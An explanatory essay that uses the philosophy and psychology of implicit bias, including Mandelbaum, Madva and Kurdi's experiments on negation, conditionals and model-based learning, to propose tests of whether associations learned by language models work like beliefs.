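# Whether learned associations in language models shape outputs the way stated beliefs do

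## What separates an association from a belief

Language models learn by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. In the process, they pick up associations between particular names or groups and good or bad qualities, and these associations do not always match the views the models state. For example, a model may rate two groups as equally trustworthy but, when asked to divide a list of words between them, assign nearly all the unpleasant words to one group.

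Suppose a user asks a model whether the people of Arden or Belmor, two invented towns, are more honest. The model answers that there is no difference and rates both seven out of ten. The user then lists five pleasant and five unpleasant adjectives and tells the model to write a town beside each. The model writes Belmor beside all five unpleasant ones, including "cruel", "filthy" and "rotten". The equal rating is a stated belief, meaning a claim or evaluation that a person or model gives in answer to a direct question. Its answers on the adjectives suggest that it also associates Belmor with unpleasant qualities.

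Effects outside the word list distinguish a belief from a bare association. Suppose the model later has to recommend a treasurer, and the candidates come from Arden and Belmor. A belief that Belmor people are dishonest would count against the Belmor candidate. It would matter much less if the job were painting a fence, and it would weaken once someone showed that the rumour was false. A bare association might not affect the recommendation, or it might bias every recommendation slightly, whatever the job, and grow stronger each time someone denied the rumour, because each denial puts "Belmor" next to "dishonest" again. Social psychologists have debated this distinction in people since the 1990s, and most of the concepts and experimental designs come from them.

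### Associations, propositions and attitudes

An association links two concepts so that one brings up the other, as salt brings up pepper, but it contains no information about how the two relate. A proposition states a relation, such as "salt is cheaper than pepper", and so can be true or false, unlike the pair "salt, pepper". Only something that can be true or false can serve as a premise. From "if there is smoke, there is fire" and "there is smoke", anyone can conclude that there is fire, an inference logicians call modus ponens. A person with only a smoke–fire association would also think of fire on seeing smoke, but would think of it on reading "there is no smoke" as well.

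An association can link one concept to another, such as nurse and hospital, or link a concept to a valence, such as spider and bad. Valence is how good or bad a person or model represents something as being.

In psychology, an explicit attitude is an evaluation that someone gives deliberately, usually by self-report. An implicit attitude is an evaluation that comes to mind automatically and that researchers measure without asking for it. A 1995 definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias*, described implicit attitudes as "introspectively unidentified (or inaccurately identified) traces of past experience". The part about introspection has not held up well. The philosopher Nick Byrd points out in *What We Can (And Can’t) Infer About Implicit Bias From Debiasing Experiments* (2019) that a gap between people's implicit and explicit attitudes does not mean that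 they are unaware of their biases.

Byrd distinguishes how reflective a process is from whether it works by association. An inference can be quick and unconscious, and a person can dwell at length on what a word brings to mind. Many psychologists instead divide thinking into a fast, automatic, associative kind and a slow, deliberate, rule-following kind, and treat each trait as evidence for the others in its group. On Byrd's distinction, an immediate answer with no written reasoning is not enough to show that a model is merely associating.

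### Measuring an attitude without asking for it

An indirect measure is a test that infers an evaluation from performance on some other task. The best known is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced in 1998. The race version runs like this:

1. The participant sorts words such as "wonderful" into good and bad by pressing one of two keys.
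2. The participant sorts photographs of faces into Black and White with the same two keys.
3. Words and faces now arrive mixed together and the categories share keys. One key stands for "Black or good", the other for "White or bad".
4. The pairing swaps, so that one key stands for "White or good" and the other for "Black or bad".

The score compares participants' speed and errors between the two mixed phases, so they never have to say what they think of either group. A participant who sorts faster when White shares a key with good gets a pro-White score. Most participants get one, including, as Byrd notes, many who explicitly express pro-Black preferences.

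The Affect Misattribution Procedure, which Keith Payne and colleagues published in 2005, does not measure response times. A picture, such as a face, flashes on the screen for less than a tenth of a second. After a short blank, a Chinese character appears just as briefly before visual noise covers it. The participant, who does not read Chinese, judges whether the character is more or less pleasant than average. The experimenter tells participants beforehand to ignore the face, but they mostly fail to, and some of their feeling about it affects how they judge the character. The score is the difference in how often a participant calls characters pleasant after faces from one group and after faces from another.

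In *Implicit Bias* (2018), the philosopher Josefa Toribio cites a comparison of indirect measures in which the test–retest reliability of the Implicit Association Test (IAT), the correlation between a person's scores on two occasions, was as low as 0.4. Psychologists usually want about 0.8. Different indirect measures of the same bias also agree poorly. Scores reflect effort, attention and self-control as well as any attitude, and an indirect measure does not necessarily measure an automatic process. The same warning applies to the word association test, a prompt-based adaptation of the IAT for language models.

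### Where a model can hold an association

Researchers can choose where to put an association in a language model and come close to installing it directly, which nobody can do with a person.

A model's weights are billions of numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed while people use the model. They store whatever the model learned about Belmor from its training text. Finetuning changes the weights by training an existing model further on a chosen set of texts. A researcher could deliberately add an association by finetuning a model on a few thousand sentences in which Belmor appears near unpleasant words.

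The context is the text the model is currently processing, including the user's question, any attached documents and the conversation so far. A remark about Belmor in the context can influence the answer without changing the weights, and its influence ends with the conversation. The model can also use the remark's exact wording, including the word "not", whereas an association in the weights may have no original sentence the model can consult.

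Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes to get from its input to its next word. Steering means adding a chosen direction to those activations while the model processes text. To get a direction for "unpleasant", a researcher might subtract the average activations on pleasant passages from the average on unpleasant ones. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as valence, from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

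Models also keep a KV ("key-value") cache, which stores internal results from earlier text for use in producing later text. A researcher can steer the model only while it processes the word "Belmor", switch the steering off, and check whether the text written afterwards changes. If it does, the cache carried the effect forward.

### Three tests of integration

Integration is the degree to which a learned valence responds to logic, serves as a premise and guides choices, each of which can be tested.

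**The logic test** checks whether the valence changes with what the evidence implies. Suppose one group of readers sees twenty statements that a new drug causes headaches, and another sees twenty statements that it prevents them. Both groups see the drug's name next to "headaches" equally often, so a purely associative learner should come to dislike the drug in either group. The co-occurrence effect is the change in evaluation caused by two things appearing together, regardless of what was said about them. The inference effect is the change caused by what the information implies, with co-occurrence held fixed. A belief should show a clear inference effect. It may also show some co-occurrence effect, since people with sound beliefs about a medicine can still find its name unpleasant.

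**The premise test** checks whether the valence leads to further conclusions. It is easy to run badly. If a model has learned that Belmor's water is foul and then predicts that Belmor's residents are unhealthy, a general negative association with Belmor could produce the same answer as reasoning, because "foul" and "unhealthy" are both bad. A better version pairs a bad premise with a good conclusion. The tester tells the model that every town with foul water will receive a large government grant, then asks which town is about to receive money. Only a model that uses the foul water as a premise would conclude something good about Belmor from something bad.

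**The choice test** checks whether the valence affects what the model picks. With a model, the result can be a matter of degree, because a researcher can read off the probability of each answer. The choice margin is the log-probability of one option minus the log-probability of the other, and it can shift even when the model's final pick stays the same. A shift alone is weak evidence of belief, because an association that ignores the user's goal could also cause it. Varying the goal helps distinguish the two. A belief that Belmor people are cruel should count against a Belmor candidate when the user wants a babysitter, but in the candidate's favour when the user is casting a villain.

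A learned valence can pass one of these tests and fail the others, so integration comes in degrees and in different mixtures.

### Can argument change an association?

The philosophical dispute is about people, and it starts with a claim about what can change an association. In *Attitude, Inference, Association* (2014), Eric Mandelbaum first distinguishes three things called association: a way of learning, a structure in the mind, and a kind of step from one thought to the next. One can occur without another. Learning by repeated pairing can produce a full proposition. In a story that is probably apocryphal, the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's students shuffled their papers whenever he wrote on the right side of the board, and he might well have come to think that writing there makes students restless. Full propositions can also follow one another out of habit, without inference, as when the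 thought "it is 10 pm" brings on "I should go to the pub".

Both points apply to language models. A model trained on which words follow which may still have learned more than associations, and it may produce a run of well-formed sentences without inferring each from the last.

On Mandelbaum's account, only extinction and counterconditioning can change an associative structure. In extinction, one half of the pair keeps appearing without the other until the link fades. In counterconditioning, a stimulus is paired with the opposite valence. Reasons have no effect, so someone who gets hungry at the sound of a bell will still get hungry after hearing a good argument that they shouldn't. If an argument does change an implicit attitude, and the pairings can't explain the change, then the attitude is not an association.

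Mandelbaum then collects cases where this seems to happen. The neatest is a 2005 study by Bertram Gawronski and colleagues. Participants saw a photograph of a stranger along with uniformly good or uniformly bad statements about that person, then learned whether the stranger liked or disliked a newcomer. If only association mattered, participants should have evaluated a newcomer disliked by a nasty person negatively, because both the person and the dislike are bad. On an indirect measure, they evaluated the newcomer positively, in line with "the enemy of my enemy is my friend." Blocking the negative association, as an associationist might propose, would produce only a neutral evaluation. The obvious explanation for how two negatives led to a positive evaluation is that participants made an inference.

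In another study, Pablo Briñol and colleagues had students read either strong or weak arguments for hiring more African American professors. Both sets mentioned such professors equally often, yet the strong arguments led to more favourable IAT scores. Aiden Gregg and colleagues invented two tribes. They had some participants complete 240 rounds of pairing the tribes with good or bad words, and asked others simply to suppose that one tribe was savage and the other peaceful. The IAT showed the same bias in both groups. When the second group then heard that two new tribes were equivalent to the original pair, the bias carried over to the new tribes.

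Mandelbaum concludes that implicit attitudes are mostly unconscious beliefs with propositional structure. On his view, a person with an implicit bias against Black men believes that Black men are dangerous, without endorsing that belief, rather than just linking "Black man" with "danger". One awkward result for this view is that the bias shrank but did not reverse when Gregg's team asked participants to suppose they had mixed up the tribes. Mandelbaum replies that many ordinary beliefs survive good evidence against them. That is fair, but it makes the belief view harder to refute, because a bias that doesn't respond to reasons no longer counts against the view, even though one that does respond still supports it.

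### Indirect routes

Most of the replies accept that argument changed the scores but question how. Alex Madva, in *Why implicit attitudes are (probably) not beliefs* (2015), compares this to persuading you to stand up, which makes your blood pressure drop. Nobody would conclude that blood pressure is sensitive to argument, because the argument affected it only by getting you to stand. Madva thinks feelings may play the same part with attitudes. A strong case for hiring Black professors prompts pleasant thoughts, and the pleasantness of those thoughts may be what changes the attitude. Briñol's team interpreted their own results similarly. When participants listed their thoughts, the balance of favourable and unfavourable ones accounted for the effect of argument quality. Madva adds that studies of this kind rarely retest people even after a short delay, so the arguments may have changed the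 score for a few minutes without changing the attitude.

The enemy-of-my-enemy result is harder to attribute to pleasant thoughts, since nobody said anything pleasant about the newcomer. But Toribio mentions that the flip appeared only when participants learned that the stranger was nasty before they learned whom the stranger disliked. If the stored attitudes were working as premises, the order should not matter, because the same premises support the same conclusion whichever arrives first. It looks more as though participants reasoned while they were learning about the newcomer and then stored a simple valence.

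Toribio also argues more generally that biased behaviour has several causes. One influential model of performance on these tests has four components: the association itself, working out the correct response, overcoming bias, and guessing. An argument could affect any of these. In one experiment, white students heard that 81% of their peers either shared or rejected their racial views, and then chose a chair in a waiting room where a Black student was already sitting. Prejudiced students who had heard that their peers disagreed sat closer. Mandelbaum interprets this as beliefs adjusting to evidence, while Toribio thinks the association may have stayed intact and the news gave the students a reason to hold it in check.

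Byrd identifies a logical error in the belief view. A bias that shifts in response to argument is not purely associative, but it could still be partly associative. Concluding that it is not associative at all is like concluding that calories do not affect weight because scientists have found other causes of weight change. This seems right, and it also matters for language models, where a single result could easily reflect both co-occurrence and inference.

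### Blindness to "not"

Madva's positive argument is that implicit attitudes, unlike beliefs, are insensitive to logical form, meaning the parts of a thought, such as "not" and "if", that determine what would make it true. Sensitivity to logical form is a weaker requirement than following the evidence. Someone can understand the news that a close friend has done something shameful and still refuse to accept it, but a person who reacts identically to being told that John is a Freemason and that he is not has failed to understand what was said. The distinction is useful for models because a model that keeps its view despite contrary evidence may still have processed that evidence correctly.

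A state that is sensitive to logical form meets two testable conditions. It responds differently to thoughts with different logical forms, and similarly to thoughts that express the same logical form in different words. Madva thinks implicit attitudes fail both. Evidence that they fail the first comes from experiments in which repeatedly rejecting a stereotype strengthened it, and from a study by Tal Moran and Yoav Bar-Anan with cartoon aliens. Some aliens appeared just before a horrible scream began and others just before it ended. Participants said they preferred the aliens that ended the scream, but on an indirect measure both kinds did worse than aliens that appeared alongside a pleasant melody.

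The evidence on the second condition is much thinner. In a simulated shooting task, participants who rehearsed "If I see a person with a gun, then I will shoot" made fewer errors than participants who rehearsed "I will always shoot a person I see with a gun". The two plans mean nearly the same thing, so word order may explain the difference, but the second plan is also harder to parse. Madva acknowledges such gaps, including that researchers had not yet compared affirming and denying the same stereotype, and the title therefore includes the word "probably".

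Neil Levy's *Neither Fish nor Fowl* (2014) places implicit attitudes between associations and beliefs. Levy argues that they have propositional structure but respond too patchily to other mental states to count as beliefs, and calls them "patchy endorsements". Levy's blog post *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility* gives the example that people will pay extra for clothes worn by a celebrity they like, but less extra once the clothes have been washed. Laundry has pleasant associations, so associations alone would not explain the drop. People seem to be making something more like an inference about contact. But implicit attitudes can also miss a simple negation, so they don't behave much like ordinary beliefs. In Levy's example, a container labelled "not poison" bothers people, as though the "not" were missing.

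### What the tests can show about storage

The last disagreement is over whether any of this reveals the format in which a mind stores an attitude. Toribio denies that sensitivity to logic implies propositional structure and offers pain as a counterexample. Patients who believe that an injection contains a painkiller often feel less pain even when it contains none, yet hardly anyone thinks that pain is a proposition. Disgust is similar. People enjoy a smell when they think it comes from cheese and recoil from it when they think it comes from faeces. Toribio concedes that these cases are not decisive, because some philosophers think that pain and disgust have representational content. As in the blood pressure example, the reasoning involves a belief, which then changes a state that has no logic of its own.

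Toribio prefers the associationist view for a different reason: it best explains why implicit attitudes resist argument and mirror the social world. After a year at a women's college, where most of the staff were women, students showed much less implicit gender bias about leadership, but their explicit views had not changed. This supports the associationist view less than it seems to, because the year repeatedly paired women with leadership but also gave students evidence that women lead. That evidence should have changed an unconscious belief too.

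The four views make different predictions for the logic test and the premise test:

| View | What an implicit attitude is | If the implication changes and the pairings stay fixed | As a premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandelbaum | A belief, usually unconscious | The valence can follow the implication, though it may resist as stubborn beliefs do | Leads to new conclusions, including good ones from bad premises |
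| Levy | A patchy endorsement with propositional structure | The valence follows some changes and misses others, often negation | Supports some inferences and not others |
| Madva | A different kind of state from belief, of unspecified format | No direct change; any shift comes through feelings or self-control | Does not serve as one |
| Toribio | An association | Behaviour may change, because other processes regulate it | Any inference belongs to other processes |

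The choice test does less to separate them, since all four accept that implicit attitudes influence behaviour. They disagree about whether that influence involves anything like reasoning, so it matters whether reversing the goal also reverses the choice.

The table also shows why results on these tests are better evidence about processing than about storage. Mandelbaum and Levy agree that implicit attitudes have propositional structure but expect different results. Madva and Toribio could accept the same results, though only Toribio commits to a format. Madva deliberately stays neutral, arguing that it is contentious to infer a state's internal structure from how it responds.

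The gap is wider in a language model. Its weights are arrays of numbers whether it has learned a fact or a prejudice, and nobody will find the sentence "Belmor people are cruel" by looking through them. A bare association could pass the premise test if it led the model to write "Belmor has a bad reputation" partway through its reasoning and then reason from that sentence, and a well-learned proposition could fail because nothing in the question brought it up. The test shows whether the valence reached the model's reasoning in that setting, but not how it got there.

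## Experiments on whether people's implicit attitudes follow logic

Philosophers argue over experiments from many research programmes, but few of those experiments hold the word pairings fixed while changing only the logic. The psychologist Benedek Kurdi and his collaborators have tested the role of logic more directly, in experiments with hundreds or thousands of participants. They often use invented names and groups, such as Ibbonif and the Laapians, so that participants start with no attitude towards them and learn everything about them from the experimenter. The results are mixed, and Kurdi co-wrote some of the best evidence on both sides.

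### Two theories of how attitudes form

Dual-process theories hold that explicit attitudes come from propositions and can change as soon as someone learns a new fact, while implicit attitudes build up slowly from whatever occurs together in the environment. Single-process theories, also called propositional theories, hold that both kinds of attitude come from propositions. On this view, a questionnaire and a speeded sorting task can give different results because people answer them under different conditions.

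Kurdi, Gershman and Banaji (2019), in *Model-free and model-based learning processes*, argue that both theories of explicit and implicit attitudes make extreme predictions. Any agreement between the two kinds of attitude is surprising if they come from separate learning processes, and any disagreement is surprising if they come from the same one. Explicit and implicit measures usually correlate, but imperfectly. The correlation is strong for political candidates and often much weaker for racial groups. Both theories are also hard to refute, because researchers can disagree about whether the same change in attitude was fast or slow.

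Still, some results count against the idea that implicit attitudes can only build up slowly. In *Attitude Change via Repeated Evaluative Pairings Versus Evaluative Statements*, Kurdi and Banaji (2019) had some participants watch members of a group being paired repeatedly with good or bad things, while others read a statement telling them which pairings to expect. When the test followed immediately, the statement shifted IAT scores more than the pairings did. Charlesworth, Kurdi and Banaji (2020) found that children's implicit attitudes responded to statements but not to repeated pairings.

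Neither result shows that implicit attitudes follow logic, though. A sentence like "Laapians are good" also pairs a name with a positive word, and one clear pairing might have more effect than dozens of dull ones. To test for logic, an experimenter needs sentences whose meaning conflicts with the word pairings they contain.

### Reasoning with "if"

The conditional statement "If you see a blue square, Ibbonif is sincere" puts "Ibbonif" next to "sincere" without asserting that Ibbonif is sincere. Kurdi and Dunham (2021) used sentences like this one in a series of experiments with 3,928 participants, reported in *Sensitivity of implicit evaluations to accurate and erroneous propositional inferences*.

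In each trial, the participant read one or more conditionals, then saw a picture, such as a blue square or a grey blob, relevant to whether the condition held. After a series of trials, the experimenters measured explicit attitudes by self-report and implicit attitudes with the IAT or the Affect Misattribution Procedure (AMP), in which people judge an unfamiliar image just after seeing something they are told to ignore.

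The experiments involved three patterns of inference:

- **Modus ponens** goes from "if A then B" and "A" to "B". The participant sees the blue square and concludes that Ibbonif is sincere. This is valid.
- **Affirming the consequent** goes from "if A then B" and "B" to "A". To produce an opinion of Ibbonif, the trait has to be in the if-clause: "if Ibbonif is sincere, you see a blue square". The participant sees the square and concludes that Ibbonif is sincere. This is invalid, because the square could have appeared for some other reason.
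- **Denying the antecedent** goes from "if A then B" and "not A" to "not B". The participant reads the original sentence, sees a grey blob instead of a blue square, and concludes that Ibbonif is not sincere. This is invalid too, because the sentence contains no information about what Ibbonif is like when there is no blue square.

Both mistakes are common. In *Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?*, participants judged whether short abstract arguments were valid. Their accuracy was 94% on modus ponens, 56% on denying the antecedent, and 18% on affirming the consequent. Guessing between the two possible answers, "yes" and "no", would give 50% accuracy, so the 18% means that most people accepted the fallacy rather than guessed. These figures are rough because the test had only two items of each type.

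The table gives the attitude to Ibbonif that each kind of processing would produce after a single sentence containing the word "sincere":

| What the participant reads | What appears next | From the pairing alone | From valid inference | From the common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If you see a blue square, Ibbonif is sincere | Blue square | Positive | Positive | – |
| If Ibbonif is sincere, you see a blue square | Blue square | Positive | No conclusion | Positive |
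| If you see a blue square, Ibbonif is sincere | Grey blob | Positive | No conclusion | Negative |

Showing people the sentence "if you see a blue square, Ibbonif is sincere" and then a blue square cannot separate association from modus ponens, because both lead to a good opinion of Ibbonif. The experimenter has to change what follows from the sentences while keeping the pairings the same. Suppose everyone also reads "if you see a purple star, Ibbonif is cruel", so that Ibbonif appears once with a good word and once with a bad one. Half the participants then see the square and the other half see the star. If those who see the square like Ibbonif more, the pairings can't be the reason, because they were the same for everyone.

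Kurdi and Dunham varied the pairings between some groups, the pictures between others, and sometimes both, so they could estimate each effect separately and in combination. They then compared two predictions about the groups' average scores, which should be ordered by the pairings if a co-occurrence account is right and by the conclusions if a propositional account is right.

Across the studies, both implicit and explicit attitudes followed the conclusion participants drew. In the first study, participants could reach a valid conclusion by modus ponens, and their attitudes reflected it. In the others, no valid conclusion was available, but some participants drew an invalid one, and their implicit attitudes reflected it.

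Participants' mistakes test the associative account better than their correct answers do. An associationist could explain the modus ponens result by attention. Perhaps a blue square prompts participants to take the sentence seriously and store the link between "Ibbonif" and "sincere", while a different picture prompts them to discard it. The picture would then matter without any logic in the attitude itself. But discarding the link should leave participants neutral about Ibbonif, and denying the antecedent can leave them with a bad opinion, even though the only trait word in the sentence is a compliment.

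The evidence from mistakes is correlational, because experimenters can randomly assign people to see a grey blob but not to misunderstand it. People who made the mistake may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as how carefully they read. The attitude could even have produced the inference, since someone who had taken a vague dislike to Ibbonif might find "so Ibbonif is not sincere" a natural conclusion. A better experiment would manipulate the mistake, for instance by teaching half the participants beforehand why the inference is invalid. If the training prevented both the mistake and the negative attitude, the case that the mistake caused the attitude would be much stronger.

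Some of these people may also not have been reasoning badly. A parent who says "if you tidy your room, you can have ice cream" usually means that there will be no ice cream otherwise. A participant who read the experimenter's "if" as "only if" in the same way drew a valid conclusion from a slightly different premise. This doesn't weaken the evidence that inference matters. But if Kurdi and Dunham are right, implicit attitudes follow the conclusions people draw, whether or not those conclusions are valid, so "implicit attitudes follow logic" seems to be the wrong summary.

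### Reasoning with "not"

Much of the evidence that implicit attitudes ignore logic concerns negation. In *When "Just Say No" Is Not Enough* (2008), Bertram Gawronski and colleagues had some participants practise answering "no" to pairings that fitted a stereotype, while others practised answering "yes" to pairings that contradicted it. Answering "yes" weakened the automatic stereotype, but answering "no" strengthened it, as an associative account would predict. Jamie DeCoster and colleagues (2006) also reported evidence that implicit attitudes do not take in negation.

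These results deserve weight, but the training study has the gap that Madva acknowledges, since the two groups answered "yes" and "no" to different pairings. Its task was also unusual. Pressing "no" to a familiar stereotype for the fiftieth time teaches a participant nothing new about anybody, whereas someone who reads "Ibbonif is not cruel" learns something about Ibbonif and may form an attitude based on the whole sentence.

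An attitude test that requires a very fast response may also catch people before they have fully processed a "not". The Association of American Universities describes an experiment in which researchers tracked participants' cursors as they interpreted phrases such as "not hot". Participants took longer over phrases with a negation. They first treated "not hot" as closer to "hot" than to "cold", then settled on something in between. Since "not hot" doesn't mean "cold" even after people have thought about it, an implicit attitude that only partly reverses after a negation may reflect a normal understanding of the phrase.

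Kurdi, Weinreich, Dunham and colleagues (2025) tested whether negation affects implicit attitudes as people form them in *Logical operations shape the formation of implicit attitudes*. Mandelbaum, who defends the belief view, is a co-author. The experiments used affirmed and negated adjectives of two kinds. Bipolar adjectives have a clear opposite, so someone who is not polite is presumably rude. Unipolar adjectives lack one, so someone who is not heroic might be cowardly but is more likely just ordinary.

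Kurdi and colleagues conclude that negation shapes new implicit attitudes. This contradicts the simplest associative account, in which people link a name to whatever adjective accompanies it, even if the sentence contains "not".

A more careful associationist could say that participants had learned the opposites by habit. English speakers hear "not polite" used to mean "rude" so often that the phrase may bring "rude" to mind without any reasoning. Unipolar adjectives help test this because they have no single opposite. If negating them still changes attitudes, a habit of swapping in the opposite can't be the whole explanation.

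A larger effect for bipolar adjectives would be only weak evidence for habit, because people who follow the meaning should show it too. They should react more strongly to "not polite", which implies rudeness, than to "not heroic", which implies little about what a person is like.

Another possibility is that "not" is itself slightly unpleasant, since people hear it so often in refusals and prohibitions. This would lower attitudes after a negated compliment, just as logic would. But it would also lower them after a negated insult, so "not cruel" would lead to worse attitudes than "cruel". Negated insults can therefore test this explanation, since they should improve attitudes only if "not" changes the effect of the adjective.

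The explanation that holds up best is that "not" only weakens the valence of the next word. Weakening either "polite" or "heroic" would make a description less flattering, and a habit of replacing "not polite" with "rude" could make the effect larger for bipolar adjectives like "polite". Together, these two mechanisms would produce much the same pattern as an inference, so comparing bipolar with unipolar adjectives doesn't rule out the combination.

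Longer sentences could test whether implicit attitudes follow the logic of negation or whether "not" only weakens an association. In "it is false that Ibbonif is not cruel", the two negations cancel out, so anyone who followed the logic would conclude that Ibbonif is cruel. If each negation only weakened the association, participants would end up nearly neutral. "Ibbonif is not only kind but generous" is another good test, because "not" comes right before a compliment without reducing it. Even if negation only weakens associations, implicit attitudes involve more than bare association, since they respond to one piece of logical form. The question is how many other pieces they respond to.

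### Causes and bystanders

Experimenters can also keep pairings the same while varying which stimuli cause a reward. In *Implicit Evaluations Reflect Causal Information*, Kurdi, Morris and Cushman (2019) had 1,082 participants watch a machine that dispensed rewards. Some stimuli activated the machine, while others were merely present when the reward came out. Participants' implicit evaluations reflected which stimuli were responsible for the reward, whereas learning only which things occur together would have given them reason to like both kinds.

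This usefully adds to the sentence experiments because participants could see the relation for themselves, without the words "if" or "not". However, attention could also plausibly explain the result. People watching a machine are likely to look harder at whatever sets it off, and so might form a stronger association with it. To rule this out, an experiment would need bystanders that are as noticeable as the causes.

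A similar contrast comes up with social groups. *Oppressed groups engender implicit positivity* (Kurdi, Krosch and Ferguson, 2023) reports seven demonstrations, with both invented and familiar groups, that pairing a group with oppression makes people like the group. Because oppression is unpleasant, the pairing should have made people dislike it. It seems to matter whether a group suffers something bad or does it. Sympathy could explain the result, though, with a belief changing a feeling and the feeling changing the attitude.

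Moran and Bar-Anan's experiment with cartoon aliens is a counterexample. Participants said they preferred the aliens that ended the scream, but the indirect measure did not show this preference. Perhaps people react so strongly to a scream that the reaction overrides what they know about its cause, whereas their reaction to a modest reward does not. Comparing the two experiments is not enough to confirm this, because they differ in many other ways.

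### Changing the consequences

The most direct challenge to the propositional view came from experiments on reinforcement learning, which is learning from reward and punishment. Researchers distinguish two ways a learner can judge how good an option is.

A model-free learner keeps one number for each option and adjusts it after trying the option. A standard rule is

V ← V + α(r − V)

where V is the option's current value, r is the reward that followed, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the learner adjusts. Suppose that α is 0.5 and an option worth 0 pays five points every time. After the first try its value is 2.5, after the second it is 3.75, and it keeps approaching 5. The rule is cheap, but an option's value does not change until the learner tries it again.

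A model-based learner remembers what leads to what and calculates values when it needs them. Melnikoff and Kurdi, whose later experiments reopened the question, give the example of a driver who always takes Exit 1 because it leads to the cheapest petrol, then hears that the station at Exit 2 is now cheaper. Model-based values change at once, because the driver can work out that Exit 2 is now the better choice. Model-free values remain higher for Exit 1 because taking it has been rewarded every time so far.

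Kurdi, Gershman and Banaji tested which of these best describes implicit attitudes. In their three studies, 2,354 participants played a game with two invented groups, the Laapians and the Niffians. In the basic version, the player chose between a Laapian and a Niffian on each of 20 turns. Choosing the Laapian might bring up a horizontal bar and then a gain of five points, while choosing the Niffian might bring up a vertical bar and then a loss of five points. The experimenters varied which group and which bar went with winning.

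Some players then watched another 20 turns in which only the bars and points appeared. The outcomes had reversed, so the horizontal bar now led to a loss. Neither group appeared, and the players made no choices. Someone could still infer that Laapians had become a bad choice:

- Before the change: the chance that a Laapian leads to the horizontal bar (1) × the value of the bar (+5) = +5
- After the change: the chance that a Laapian leads to the horizontal bar (1) × the value of the bar (−5) = −5

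A model-free learner would still value Laapians at +5, because it had never chosen one and lost. The figures below are Cohen's d from the first study, which had 1,740 players. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary.

| Comparison | Explicit | Implicit (IAT) |
|---|---|---|
| Players who learned the game, against players who got random outcomes | 0.82 | 0.36 |
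| Players who saw only the bars change outcomes, against players who saw no change | 1.22 | 0.09 |
| Players who replayed the whole game with the outcomes reversed, against players who saw no change | 1.59 | 0.42 |

Playing the game gave people an implicit preference, so the IAT was sensitive enough to detect what they learned. Seeing the bars change outcomes had a large effect on their explicit answers but almost none on their IAT scores. IAT scores did change for players who chose the groups again and got the opposite outcomes (last row), so implicit attitudes are not fixed once they form.

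Kurdi and colleagues doubled the number of turns showing the new outcomes in a further study, and in another they made the original rewards less reliable, with each group bringing its usual outcome only 75% of the time. The implicit effect remained close to zero. Across all three studies it was 0.03, compared with 0.87 for explicit evaluations, and the data were about 13 times as likely if there was no implicit effect as if there was one. Players who remembered perfectly which group led to which bar showed the same pattern, so forgetting wasn't the reason.

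Melnikoff and Kurdi (2025), in *Model-based algorithms shape automatic evaluative processing*, reran the game with 751 participants and got the same null result on the IAT. They also found a flaw in the comparison with explicit evaluation. The 2019 measure had asked players to choose the group that would earn them points, which they could do correctly while preferring the other group. So Melnikoff and Kurdi also asked how warmly participants felt towards each group. Those answers didn't shift with the change in outcomes either.

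The paper's explanation is that players may have formed opinions about the groups' characters. A group that kept producing points would have seemed generous, and a change that happened in its absence would have given players no reason to think otherwise. Participants did rate the original winners as more moral, whether or not they had seen the outcomes change, and those who rated a group as more moral tended to have IAT scores that favoured it. But the moral difference was tiny (d = 0.09), and the paper's Bayesian analysis found the data about as likely with no difference as with one, so the explanation could easily be wrong. The warmth ratings matter more, because if people's stated liking also stays the same, the null result no longer shows a difference between implicit and explicit attitudes.

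For the next experiment, Melnikoff and Kurdi removed the social groups. In a game called Oink Fest, 989 participants tried to win a prize for growing the biggest pig. They powered a machine with either pinecones or seeds. One fuel made the machine dispense food and the other made it dispense water. The piglet grew if it got what it needed and shrank if it got the other.

After 20 turns, some participants learned that food and water had swapped effects, and others learned that the next prize would go to the smallest pig. Each change made the other fuel the better choice, though nobody had used either fuel under the new rules. This time IAT scores changed. The average preference for the original fuel was 0.38 among participants who saw no change, 0.21 among those who learned that the effects had swapped, and 0.22 among those who learned of the new prize. When another 832 participants played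 the game and took the AMP instead of the IAT, the preference fell from 0.21 to 0.03 after either change.

Melnikoff and Kurdi also used the four-component model of test performance to check whether participants were merely controlling their responses better, as Toribio's account would allow. In this exploratory analysis, learning about the new rules changed the estimates of automatic evaluation but did not significantly affect the other three components.

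The change of prize is especially informative because it altered only the goal. The piglet still responded to food and water exactly as before, and participants received no bad news about either fuel, yet the implicit preference weakened. This is close to what the choice test of integration requires, although the experiment measured a preference between fuels, not a real decision.

None of the changes reversed the implicit preference. It nearly disappeared on the AMP and roughly halved on the IAT. Explicit preferences didn't reverse either, so the lack of reversal isn't specific to implicit attitudes. A more serious problem is that Oink Fest differed from the original game in several ways. It had no social groups, but it also had familiar objects and a story that made the rules easy to remember. Melnikoff and Kurdi acknowledge that arbitrary names and bars can overload people's memory. The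 pig experiments show that implicit attitudes can reflect model-based learning, but they don't show which of the differences made this possible.

### When the reasoning happens

Implicit attitudes would not behave like this if they reflected only pairings. But some participants' attitudes also responded to a scream or to practice at saying "no" in ways that purely propositional attitudes would not. Byrd's suggestion that a bias can be partly associative fits the evidence better than a purely associative or purely propositional account.

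A dual-process theorist can go further and accept nearly all the results. Suppose a participant sees the grey blob and thinks, "So Ibbonif is not sincere. What a liar." That thought pairs "Ibbonif" with "liar", and an associative system could store the pairing without the reasoning that led to it. The same could happen when someone works out which fuel will win the next prize. Implicit attitudes would then get their content from reasoning but have no logical structure themselves.

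Melnikoff and Kurdi discuss a version of this idea from computer science, an architecture called Dyna. A Dyna learner uses its knowledge of what leads to what to simulate experiences, then trains model-free values on the simulations as if they were real. When it must evaluate something quickly, it consults only those stored values. On this account, the participants in Oink Fest could have imagined using the pinecones under the new rules and adjusted their feelings before the IAT began. Melnikoff and Kurdi consider this explanation a good candidate but have not tested it.

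Timing could help distinguish preparing attitudes in advance from reasoning at the moment of evaluation. Participants could take the test immediately after learning a new rule, after a quiet minute, or after a minute of counting backwards. The quiet minute would give them the most chance to simulate anything. If implicit attitudes change only after a quiet minute, people are probably preparing them in advance. In Oink Fest, participants watched ten more turns after hearing about the change, which left plenty of time for this preparation.

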